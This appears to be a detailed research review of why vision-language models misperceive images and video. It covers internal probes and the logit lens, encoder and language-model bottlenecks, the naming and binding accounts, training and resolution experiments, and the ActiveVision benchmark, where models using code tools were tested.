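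In REVEAL, the most informative test at a high frame rate, Sethuraman and colleagues replaced each frame of ordinary videos with four copies, each showing a different 19% of the picture as narrow vertical strips on black. When the video plays at speed, people see the strips merge into a scene. They still correctly answered 92% to 97% of the questions they had got right on the original videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about time fell from 74% to 8%, even though it received 24 frames per second. The accuracy of GPT-5-nano, which always received 75 frames, fell from 57% to 19%.

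The models could choose "Cannot determine from the video", so Gemini's score of 8% does not mean that it was confidently wrong on the rest. People also merge the strips partly because the human eye holds an image for a moment, which no model imitates. But in a control test, the researchers arranged the same masked frames in a two-by-two grid as a single picture, and every model regained most of the score it had lost. The strips were therefore legible, and the models could combine them within one picture but not across several.

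Frames may also be too coarse to capture a movement. At Gemini's default video setting, a small movement may fall entirely within the area of one token and be lost even at 24 frames per second. The movements in VET-Bench and the camera test are slow and large, which avoids most of this problem. These tests are therefore better evidence of a failure inside the model than the tests with speckles and dots.

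The newest frontier models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026. Gemini 4 Argon can request more frames from the parts of a video that matter, which could help with brief events, but these experiments predate it or leave it out. Humanity's Sixth Sense mixes still images with video, so Gemini 4 Argon's score on it does not measure how much of the remaining difficulty is due to motion.

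## Measurements inside the models

In several of the tests above, the model answered incorrectly even though the image it received contained the answer. The vision encoder may have dropped the detail, the connection to the language model may not have passed it on, or the language model may have received it without using it. With an open model, researchers can read and change the numbers at each of these stages. BlindTest's probes and Grid2Matrix had already suggested that encoders often keep information missing from the models' answers.

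### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, for example 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Each layer updates every token's internal state, which is a list of numbers.

A probe reads a property from these states. Some probes are small trained classifiers, like those in the BlindTest study. Others need no training and check, for instance, which of four patches has the state most similar to a marked patch's. A trained probe might learn the task from its examples instead of reading the answer from the states. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) also trained probes on shuffled labels to rule this out. A probe that does well with the real labels and badly with the shuffled ones must be using information in the states.

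The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, translates a model's internal states into words. After its last layer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. The logit lens applies this scoring step to a state from an earlier layer. For a patch from a photograph of a dog, the highest-scoring token might be "dog". The method can show only what a word can express, and it works poorly on early layers because the scoring step is suited to states from the last layer.

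Activation patching can show what information a model uses, whereas probes and the logit lens show only what information is present in its states. Researchers run the model on two versions of a picture, such as one in colour and one in grey, and copy some of the states from the first run into the second. If the second answer shifts towards the first, the copied states carried information that the answer depends on.

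### Reading the encoder directly

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their own encoders on six tasks that need no expert knowledge. In three, the model is shown a marked point in one picture and chooses the matching point in another from four options. Depending on the task, the match is the same spot under different lighting, the same part of a different animal, or a part with the same function, such as a handle. The other three tasks ask which of two objects is closer, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, and which picture shows a different object from the rest. The four VLMs tested share a language model, Vicuna, but have different encoders, which training had left unchanged.

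To test the encoder directly on the matching tasks, a program compared its features for the patch under the marked point with those for the patches under the four options and chose the most similar. For the style and odd-object-out tasks, it compared features of whole images. Only the depth task needed a trained probe. The table shows percent accuracy for two of the encoders, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and CLIP (trained on images with captions).

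| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 read directly | VLM with DINOv2 | CLIP read directly | VLM with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of another object | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Same spot in another photograph | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Part with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Painting in the same style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
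| Odd object out, from several views | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

The direct reading beat the full VLM on every task with all four encoders. When the researchers gave the VLM with CLIP a blank picture, four of its six scores moved by about 2 points or less, and its score on finding the same spot rose from 18.1% to 24.5%. The models kept choosing certain answer letters whether or not they had a picture, which explains how a score can fall below chance.

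Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost. The same comparison worked about as well on states from most layers of the language model, though accuracy sometimes dropped sharply in the last layer. Adding a prefix learned from 1,000 examples to the question helped little, so the wording was not the main obstacle. In most cases, training the language model on a task raised accuracy more than training the encoder or the connecting layer. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck.

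The comparison favours the encoder because the program was given the points' locations and what to compare, while the VLM had to find the letters and work out the task from the question. Some of the gap may come from the test format. These VLMs were also weak, though Fu and colleagues found a similar gap in the more widely used Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL.

Chandhok and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of the encoder, the layer that connects it to the language model, and the language model itself. The table shows accuracy in percent for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

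| Task | Encoder | After the connecting layer | Language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

On breeds and species, nearly all of the loss happened inside the language model, and a larger language model recovered only part of it. LLaVA-NeXT named 31.0% of dog breeds with 7 billion parameters and 49.4% with 34 billion, while the probe on its encoder scored about 90% in both cases. Chandhok and colleagues point out that only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds, so the model had little training in linking these features to names.

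They read the last row as evidence that the encoder loses spatial arrangement. But LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters answered 74.0% of the spatial questions correctly, while the probe on its encoder scored only 50.5%. Guesses from general knowledge can't explain the difference, because a language model without the picture scored 25.6%, about chance. The positions must have been in the encoder's output, and the probe missed them. One likely reason is that the probe received an average over all patches, which blurs where each thing is. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

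### How the language model handles the picture

Inside a language model, each token stores two lists of numbers at every layer, a key and a value. Later tokens compare their own lists, called queries, with the keys and copy in a mixture of the matching values. When the picture comes before the question, its values are the same whatever the user asks. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these values could be used to outline objects and match points between pictures.

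In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the best image values did better on all six tests than the encoder output that entered the language model. The values' ability to outline objects rose until about the 15th layer and then fell steeply. So the early layers improve the image representation, and the later ones seem to lose it as they shift to producing text. The original encoder, before joint training with the language model, beat the best values on three of the six tests, so the encoder lost some detail in joint training.

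Liu and colleagues also checked how often the values were right and the model wrong. When the task was to identify which painting shares a style, this happened in 33.3% of cases, and the reverse in 6.0%. On these questions, the values were right 81% of the time and the model 54%, while guessing would score 50%. The gap was much smaller for matching parts of objects, where the values scored 41% and the model 36%.

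Researchers have also tracked which layers use the image. *What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked a model's access to the image tokens in all but the middle layers, and the model's descriptions stayed about as accurate. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that deeper layers attend to the right part of the image even when the model's answer is wrong. These errors are therefore unlikely to come from attending to the wrong place, though attention to a region doesn't prove that the model read it correctly.

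### Things with and without names

These studies did not explain why a language model fails to use the visual information it has. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that VLMs compare things by name. If a point marked in one picture is on a bicycle's pedal, the model can look for "pedal" in the other. If the point is where two tubes of the frame meet, no common word fits, and the model has to compare shapes instead.

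They tested this with three kinds of material, always asking which of four marked options matches a reference:

- Points on real objects. The researchers sorted 23,154 questions by whether the reference point has a familiar name, which gave 11,362 named and 11,792 unnamed ones.
- Shapes. Ten common shapes, such as a star and a circle, served as known shapes. A program drew the unknown ones as random squiggles.
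- Faces. Celebrities that the model could identify served as known faces, and computer-generated people as unknown ones. An image generator made four new pictures of each person, so that both groups had the same style. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the model couldn't match them by sex or ethnicity.

Each model was tested both with a direct prompt, which required a letter at once, and with a prompt that let it reason step by step first. A probe that needed no training then compared the model's internal states for the reference with those for the four options. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance is 25%.

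| Material | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed points | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Known shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Random squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Famous faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The squiggles are the best evidence for the naming account. From known shapes to squiggles, the probe's score fell 14 points, while the score for the model's better answer fell 43. The near-perfect scores on known shapes also show that the model could follow the format, which the results of Fu and colleagues leave uncertain.

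The results for faces are weaker evidence that the model fails to use what its internal states contain. The probe scored about 19 points lower on unknown faces than on famous ones, and the model's better answer scored about 20 points lower. Most of that drop could therefore come from internal states that distinguish unfamiliar faces less well, rather than from a failure to use those states. The results for points on real objects fall in between, with a loss of 7 points for the probe and 17 for the answers. The probe's scores are also slightly inflated, because they come from the best layer for each test.

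Reasoning in words widened the gap between known shapes and squiggles. It raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on known shapes from 54.1% to 97.3% but left its accuracy on squiggles at about chance, at 27.3%. In one reply about a squiggle, the model described a "roof-like" top, claimed to find it in one of the options and chose wrongly. This fits Kanade and Ganu's suggestion that reasoning helps only when the relevant features can be described in words.

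The pattern did not hold in two of the smallest models, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, where the gap between probe and answer was larger for named points than for unnamed ones. However, both models performed so close to chance that the comparison means little.

Shahgir and colleagues also asked which of four paintings matched another in style. They counted two paintings as having the same style if one person had painted both, so a model could find the answer by naming the painters. With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 73.0% of the time when it could identify the painters and 37.2% when it couldn't. On this task the probe also did much worse on unfamiliar painters, at 51.2% against 68.2% for familiar ones.

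### Names that surface between the layers

The logit lens shows names for an image's contents emerging across a model's layers. In Gemma-3-12B, the lens gave unrelated words such as "and" for a patch from a star until about layer 30. Words like "pointed" and "triangle" appeared next, and at about layer 34 the top word became "star". Later layers gave "five", presumably for the five points. For a picture of the singer Jungkook, the lens gave his name and then "BTS", his band. For a patch from a squiggle, it gave "legs".

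To measure this over many pictures, Shahgir and colleagues collected the top words for all the patches of each object and compared the objects in pairs:

distance = 1 − (words in both sets / words in either set)

If one shape gives "star", "pointed" and "five" and another gives "circle", "round" and "five", they share one of five distinct words, so the distance between them is 0.8. In both models tested, known shapes and faces were consistently further apart than unknown ones. This result is partly built into the measure, because the vocabulary has a different word for each known shape and none for any squiggle. Training provides better evidence that names matter, because models that learned made-up names for squiggles matched them far more accurately.

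Most image patches never decode to the name of the object they show. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) applied the logit lens to 253 photographs and found that, even in the best layer, an average of 6.5% of visual tokens gave the correct word. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) found patterns in the states that track a patch's position in the image. The logit lens would probably miss these patterns because positions seldom have their own word. In the Qwen model the paper examined, the patterns became more common in deeper layers. Information about layout therefore survives far into the language model, even though VLMs often get left and right wrong.

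### When the picture contradicts expectation

A model shown a picture of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder may call the bird a parrot. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied such conflicts between image and expectation in eleven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They kept only pictures for which the model preferred the expected answer when asked without the image. When given the image, the models gave the answer shown in it 64% to 82% of the time.

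They first tested whether two things affect the outcome, the clarity of the image and the strength of the expectation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log τ − b · π + c

Here p is the chance that the answer follows the image, τ is the clarity of the image, which was lowered with blur or noise, and π is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer without the image. For LLaVA-1.5, b is 0.22, so when the expectation becomes one logit stronger, the odds that the answer follows the image fall by a fifth. For example, p would fall from 73% to about 69%. Both a and b were clearly above zero in ten of the eleven models. But clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so they are weak predictors of any single answer.

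On heavily blurred pictures, restoring only the object that contradicts the expectation raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points. Restoring an equal area elsewhere had little effect.

Activation patching showed at what depth the image takes effect. The researchers ran each model on a colour picture and overwrote some of its states with those from a grey copy, one band of layers at a time. In the early layers, overwriting the image tokens had the full effect, and overwriting the position where the model writes its answer had none. In the late layers this was mostly reversed. The crossover came between 53% and 74% of the way through the model. Only its depth is informative, because the information starts in the image tokens and has to end up in the answer, which makes some crossover inevitable. The depth was about the same when the image agreed with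 the expectation, which suggests that these models have no separate route for surprising pictures.

In Gemma-3-12B, the balance shifted away from the image tokens at 59% of the model's 48 layers, or about layer 28. A finer measurement put the shift a few layers later. The word "star" became readable in the image tokens at about layer 34. If the same timing holds for the star, much of the evidence had already left those tokens by then, and the model may not have used the name in that form. The name could also have existed earlier in a form that the logit lens can't read. Nobody has run both measurements on the same pictures.

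The researchers then looked for the parts of the models that carry evidence from the image into the answer. Each layer has several attention heads, which fetch information from other tokens in parallel. Disabling 20 selected heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image, in seven of the eight architectures. Amplifying the same heads reversed 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the expectation.

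Vankadaru and DuTell specified 19 tests in advance, of which two succeeded on every model and seven failed. When they tried ordinary photographs with three LLaVA models, the contradicting object no longer mattered more than the rest of the picture.

### Predicting the kind of error

A model asked which country a palace is in can fail because it doesn't recognise the palace or because it doesn't know where it is. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues describe this as a two-step problem in *Too Late to Recall*, and argue that VLMs often recall facts less well than the language models they are built on.

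Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted such failures in four open models, using 6,979 questions about photographs of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, animals and plants. A model counted as recognising the subject if it said yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it recognised the subject but answered the question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question. A correct second answer meant that the model had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture.

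The most common failure was not knowing the fact, which happened on 51% to 64% of the questions about animals and plants and about 37% of the others. The model failed to recognise the subject on 6% to 26% of questions, and on 13% to 21% it recalled the fact only when given the name. That last group may include recognition errors, because a model that knows only that a photograph shows some kind of moth could pass the yes-or-no check and still need the species name to answer.

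The researchers then trained probes to predict the kind of failure before the model wrote anything. The table reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a probe ranks the target cases above the others. Random ranking scores roughly the target cases' share of the data, so when they are common, a high score can still be only a small improvement over chance.

| What the probe predicts | Random ranking | Best probe |
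|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 74.5 | 86.7 |
| Whether a recognition failure comes from a damaged picture | 31.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the model will answer correctly after recognising the subject | 29.6 | 62.7 |
| Whether the model lacks the fact or only fails to recall it | 49.8 | 53.5 |

The probe that scored 97.0 may only be detecting the blur, noise and compression that the researchers added to the pictures. The 62.7 is more useful because it means that the model's state before the first word contains some warning of a wrong answer. The probes could hardly separate missing facts from facts that the model failed to recall.

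### Encoders that discard detail

One explanation for VLMs' poor perception is that CLIP and similar encoders learn from captions, which rarely mention an exact outline or position. If this were the main cause, probes on the encoder should fail where the VLM fails, and encoders trained without captions should keep more detail.

The results support the second prediction. DINOv2 beat CLIP on five of the six tasks in Fu and colleagues' study, and led by 29 points at finding the same spot in another photograph. But the VLM with DINOv2 did no better on that task than the one with CLIP, so the better encoder alone didn't help. The first prediction mostly fails, because direct readings of the encoder beat the VLM's answers on counting, identifying breeds and matching.

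The encoder is still a plausible cause of failures on very fine patterns and motion. The AllSpark Team's encoder hardly distinguished fine gratings, and Sethuraman and colleagues' probes decoded camera movement poorly.

### The binding problem

Binding is the ability to tell which features belong to which object. If a model represents colours and shapes separately, a picture with a red T and a black L activates the same codes as a picture with a black T and a red L: "red", "black", "T" and "L". A separate code for every combination would avoid the confusion, but ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 codes instead of 20. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) argues that VLMs represent features separately and that this is why they have trouble with several objects.

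This account predicts that errors should increase with the number of objects, especially when objects share features, and that a single object should cause no trouble. BlindTest's crowding results fit this prediction, since the models often named the letter next to the circled one. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found supporting evidence inside the models, which track objects with internal markers for their positions. The markers were less distinct when objects in a picture shared features, and the models made more errors on those pictures. Directly changing the markers improved the results, which shows that they are a cause of the errors. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces information about the order of objects mainly to the encoder and partly to the language model, and reports that amplifying this information corrected binding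 errors in natural images.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) found that an encoder's summary token, a single list of numbers for the whole picture, holds less than half of the binding information. Most VLMs pass on the tokens for individual patches, though, and *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) found binding information using probes that concentrate on one part of the picture.

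Binding has probably become less of an obstacle for the best models. In Wick's experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always found a red T among red Ls and black Ts, a classic test of binding, while GPT-4o did no better than chance.

### Language priors and the pull of names

If language priors dominate, a model should give similar answers with and without the picture, and it should fail most when the picture contradicts common knowledge. The altered flags and five-legged animals fit this, as do the letter choices that Fu and colleagues recorded with blank pictures. But priors can't explain the squiggle results, because general knowledge doesn't favour one squiggle over another. The naming account explains those results better. It also explains why models do so much worse on dog breeds, for which they have seen few labelled examples, than on everyday objects.

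Naming, in turn, can't explain the error with the blender and cupcake in Khemlani and colleagues' work. The models could name both of these common objects but mixed up which was on the left, which looks like a binding error. The explanations seem to cover different failures, and a single wrong answer may have several causes. In a crowded picture of unfamiliar shapes, for example, a model has to keep several objects apart without names to compare.

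### Small models and closed ones

Nearly all these measurements come from open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of Claude, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini. The gap between the probe and the better answer seems to shrink with size. On squiggles, it was 45 points in Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters, 43 with 4 billion and 29 with 8 billion. The probe's scores didn't rise steadily with size, so most of the change came from better use of the same kind of information. A frontier model might have closed the gap, or might still fail on harder shapes.

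Vankadaru and DuTell could run only the behavioral part of their tests on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three relied on the image more when it was clearer, as the open models did. When the researchers cropped a picture to the contradicting object, the models gave the answer matching that object 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of equal size. These results show that the frontier models rely on the same part of the picture as the open models, but not whether the evidence takes the same path inside them.

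## Effects of training, resolution and image tools

Measurements inside a model suggest where it loses information. Researchers can test this separately by changing one thing and asking the same questions again. If accuracy recovers when the model receives more pixels, the input was too coarse. If it recovers after a little training, the architecture could do the task but the original training had not taught it.

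When training fails to fix a weakness, as in the SpookyBench experiment, the result is weaker evidence than a success, because more training might have worked. A success can also mislead, because the model may have learned a trick that works only on the test it was trained for. The most useful training experiments therefore test the model on material unlike its training examples.

### Teaching names and teaching comparison

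VLMs match stars and circles far better than random squiggles, and Shahgir and colleagues think this is because squiggles have no names. If so, giving squiggles even meaningless names should help models match them. To test this, they trained two small open models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B, to answer "What is the name of this object?" for each squiggle. Depending on the run, the names were everyday words such as "cup", people's names such as "Mary", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". Each training example was a single image with at most two shapes, so the models got no practice at the matching test itself, where guessing scores 25%.

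| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B (%) | Gemma-3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| People's names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Everyday words | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Every kind of name helped. In its written reasoning, a trained model would call the reference a brick, call option D a brick and choose D. The two models benefited most from different kinds of name, and this remains unexplained. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that name length plays a part, since an everyday word takes one token and a random string nearly five, but length alone should have favoured the same names in both models.

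Names can only help with shapes that have them, so the team also trained the original models directly on the matching task, using 1,000 pairs of squiggle pictures. They then tested the models on shapes not seen in training. Some were new squiggles, simpler or more complex than those in training (complexity is the number of points the curve passes through). Others were small mazes with straight walls, which look nothing like squiggles.

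| Test shapes | Qwen3-VL-2B before / after (%) | Gemma-3-4B before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New squiggles, 30 points (as in training) | 28.8 / 98.7 | 31.9 / 98.7 |
| New squiggles, 50 points | 25.9 / 76.1 | 27.2 / 82.7 |
| New squiggles, 100 points | 28.7 / 61.4 | 27.0 / 63.2 |
| Mazes, grid size 5 | 28.6 / 90.5 | 31.9 / 99.3 |
| Mazes, grid size 10 | 24.0 / 62.8 | 28.0 / 81.1 |

Direct training generalised better than teaching the model names for shapes. It gave near-perfect scores on unseen shapes, while the best result from naming was 86.0%, on shapes whose names the model had learned. The logit lens also showed fewer distinct words in the directly trained model's states than in those of the model trained on everyday words, although the directly trained model was more accurate. This suggests that it compared the shapes themselves and did not invent its own names for them.

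Training on a thousand examples raised both models' accuracy from near chance to almost perfect, so their architecture doesn't prevent them from comparing unfamiliar shapes. Ordinary training on captions and questions apparently rarely requires this skill.

Performance on other kinds of pictures improved less. Qwen's accuracy rose by 16 points on matching faces and by 10.7 points on matching parts of real objects, while Gemma's rose by 8.7 and 5.8. Some of these gains may come from learning the test format, since the untrained Qwen model scored only 54.1% on stars and circles when it had to answer immediately. Both models are very small. Similarly, Molmo2 learned to follow the cups in the shell game after training, but the training games were like those in the test.

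### A training diet that starts with poor sight

Newborns see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images, and their sight sharpens over years, while image classifiers usually train on sharp pictures from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether this difference explains why classifiers rely on texture more than people do, in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*.

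Researchers collected decades of measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and used them to write a program that alters training pictures. The program blurs each picture, weakens its colours and removes patterns too faint for a person of the simulated age to see, then relaxes all three limits as training proceeds. In one version, each pass through the training pictures stands for two months of life, so 25 years take 150 passes. The researchers always tested the finished networks on ordinary sharp pictures.

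The main experiments trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 on the cue-conflict pictures and correctly named 63.0% of ordinary photographs. A mild version of the training diet raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version most strongly tuned towards shape reached 0.90, compared with about 0.96 for adults. Eight other network designs showed similar gains.

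The order of the training pictures mattered. The networks chose the shape less often when the team applied the same amounts of blur, faintness and colour loss in random order. Contrast had a larger effect than blur. The network reached a shape bias of 0.73 when only contrast developed over time, 0.41 when only sharpness did, and 0.85 with all three limits. Lu and colleagues argue that the strong contrasts in a blurred picture mostly come from the outlines of whole objects and the weak ones from texture, so removing the weak ones leaves the network with little except shape to learn from.

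The team chose its three versions of the diet partly by their shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures in a smaller run, and those pictures don't separate shape from texture cleanly in any case. IllusionBench is better evidence. It has 6,874 pictures in which a natural scene forms one of 16 shapes, like the hidden figures that the VLMs failed on in GestaltBench. ResNet-50 named the shape in only 36.2% of them after training on the strongest version of the diet, but that was up from 8.7% after ordinary training. GPT-4o scored 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%, even though their prompts told them to look for a shape.

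Lu and colleagues also report that the diet made networks more resistant to image corruptions and to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. Better performance on blurred pictures would be expected, since the networks trained on them. All of these networks are image classifiers or similar vision networks. A VLM with such an encoder might rely more on shape, but only if its language model uses what the encoder provides.

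### More pixels

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It was the first model on the high-resolution tier and accepts more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models. Anthropic expected this to help most with dense screenshots, complex diagrams and work that depends on exact positions.

The most informative results come from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of whether a model can find a given control, such as a button, on a screenshot. Secondary reports of Anthropic's figures label them differently. BestHub's *Claude Opus 4.7’s Visual and Long‑Context Leap* gives a rise from 57.7% to 69.0% at low resolution, then 79.5% and 87.6% at high resolution. BestHub's *Claude Opus 4.7* adds that the 87.6% involved tools and gives 83.1% for the older Opus 4.6 at low resolution. These numbers fit together if the 83.1% also involved tools:

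| Model | Resolution | Tools | Controls found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | low | no | 57.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | low | yes | 83.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | low | no | 69.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | high | no | 79.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | high | yes | 87.6 |

On this reading, the higher resolution raised Opus 4.7's score by 10.5 points. Other changes between the two models added 11.3 points, the gain at the old resolution. All Things How, a technology site, attributes the 69.0% to Opus 4.6, which would make it impossible to separate the effect of resolution from that of the new model.

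The same difficulty affects Opus 4.7's result on a visual-acuity test from the security company XBOW, where it scored 98.5%, up from 54.5% for Opus 4.6. Such a large jump would be expected if the older model's images were too coarse to read, but both the resolution and the model changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution.

Other tasks gained little. All Things How reports that Opus 4.7 scored 78.6% on LAB-Bench FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers, up from 74.0% for Opus 4.6. Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.7% at low resolution and 85.2% at normal resolution on VideoMME, a general set of questions about videos, so most of those questions evidently don't require fine detail.

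Higher resolution helps models read small details, but it helps much less with counting, comparing or tracing large shapes that are already clear in the image, as in BlindTest's line and circle drawings and the coarser grids of Grid2Matrix.

### Cropping, zooming and looking again

A model with image tools can write a short command or program. Separate software runs it on the original file and returns the result as a new image. The encoder processes this image like any other, and the model then either answers or issues another command.

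When Claude's standard tier shrinks a 4K screenshot until its letters are too small to read, the model can still locate the text and use an image tool to crop a region of 1,000 by 700 pixels around it. The crop takes 36 × 25 = 900 tokens and fits within the tier's limits, so the letters keep their full height of 12 pixels. In the ScreenSpot-Pro results, tools seem to have added 25 points to Opus 4.6's score at low resolution, more than twice the gain Opus 4.7 got from higher resolution.

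Cropping helps only if the model picks the right region. *3DHarnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that rebuilds a three-dimensional object, and in one setting the model chooses its own views of the object. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3 did worse when they had to choose. Gemini's reconstructions improved substantially when it received the views that Claude Fable 5 had collected, so its main problem was choosing views. MiniMax M3 also had trouble using good views. This comparison covered only ten objects.

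Models can also write code that measures the picture. For example, a program can count the grass fields in an aerial photograph by marking every pixel within a certain range of green, joining marked pixels that touch, and counting the separate groups. If the grass is evenly green, the count will be exact, and the model doesn't have to count the fields itself.

### ActiveVision

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test made of questions that nobody can answer at a glance. Its 17 tasks fall into three families. Some require searching the whole picture, such as counting the separate loops in a tangle. Others require following a path, such as listing the coloured regions that a rope crosses. The rest require comparing details in different places, such as counting the patches of cloth that match a template.

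A program draws each picture with objects at random positions and irregular outlines, so a short description in words is useless. An image generator then redraws the picture as a realistic scene. A chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints, and tangled curves become ropes on driftwood. Models received only the realistic version, and only exactly correct answers counted.

The test has five pictures per task, or 85 in all. Six frontier models took the test without tools, each at its highest reasoning setting. Three models also took it as coding agents, which could write and run programs and look at the results.

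| Model | Solved without tools (of 85) | Solved with code (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 (10.6%) | 32 (37.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 (8.2%) | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 (5.9%) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (4.7%) | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 (3.5%) | 43 (50.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 (2.4%) | 21 (24.7%) |
| People (average of three, no tools) | 81.7 (96.1%) | not tested |

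Opus 4.7 evidently did poorly despite its higher resolution limit. More reasoning also helped little. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 2.4% at its lowest reasoning setting to 10.6% at its highest, while its cost per question rose almost a hundredfold. At the lowest setting, it did no better than without the picture.

On counting tasks, all the models undercounted, and by more in more crowded pictures. On three tasks that ask for the sequence of points or regions along a curve, the models usually went wrong within the first two steps, and no model listed a whole sequence correctly in 18 complete runs of the test. When asked which parts of two panels differed, GPT-5.5 answered "none" on nearly every question at its three highest reasoning settings and missed every real difference. With no reasoning, it missed 73% of them.

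Five pictures per task is too small a sample to conclude much from individual tasks. GPT-5.5 solved none on 11 of the 17 tasks, but a model that could solve 45% of such pictures would fail all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). For the whole test, the 95% range is about 6% to 19% for GPT-5.5 and about 1% to 10% for Claude Fable 5. These ranges overlap, so the ranking of the models without tools is unreliable, but the gap between every model and people is clear.

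The pictures come from an image generator that redrew the scenes. The redrawing probably didn't change the correct answers, since people got 96.1% right, which would be unlikely with a faulty answer key.

Zhang and colleagues tested models available in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 were released. Later models may well score higher, since GPT-6 Astra solved most of the few line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench when given three attempts at each.

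### Why writing code did not close the gap

Using code raised Claude Fable 5's score from 3 pictures to 43, a far larger gain than any model got from reasoning. But the benefit depended on the task. The three agents solved between 43% and 66% of the comparison tasks, where a program can cut out the template and measure how well it fits elsewhere. On the path-following tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 1 of 25 pictures, Opus 4.8 solved 3 and Fable 5 solved 10. None of the three solved any of the five tangles of loops.

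Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the remaining failures and illustrate them with examples. One is that simple image-processing code breaks down on realistic textures. In one picture, lines join at nodes on a cobbled street, and the model has to count the areas they enclose. For a connected drawing whose lines meet only at nodes, Euler's formula gives the answer:

enclosed areas = lines − nodes + 1

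The picture has 77 lines and 68 nodes, so the correct answer is 10. GPT-5.5 used the right formula and wrote a program to pick out the lines by colour, but the gaps between the cobbles caused the program to miscount. It found 67 lines and 56 nodes, so GPT-5.5 answered 12.

The other reason is that the agents didn't notice when their code went wrong. For example, Claude had to find which two openings in a hedge maze were connected. Its program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path and so linked two openings that aren't connected in the real maze. Claude then looked at its marked-up picture, wrote that the route never crossed a hedge, and gave the wrong answer. A person would probably have spotted the error from the same picture.

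Four chosen examples can't show how often each kind of failure occurred. But the agents failed even after looking repeatedly, so the chance to look again was not enough by itself. Fable 5's agent viewed an average of 19 images and ran 20 pieces of code per question. It took about 14 minutes and $7.63 of computing per question, while people needed about half a minute.

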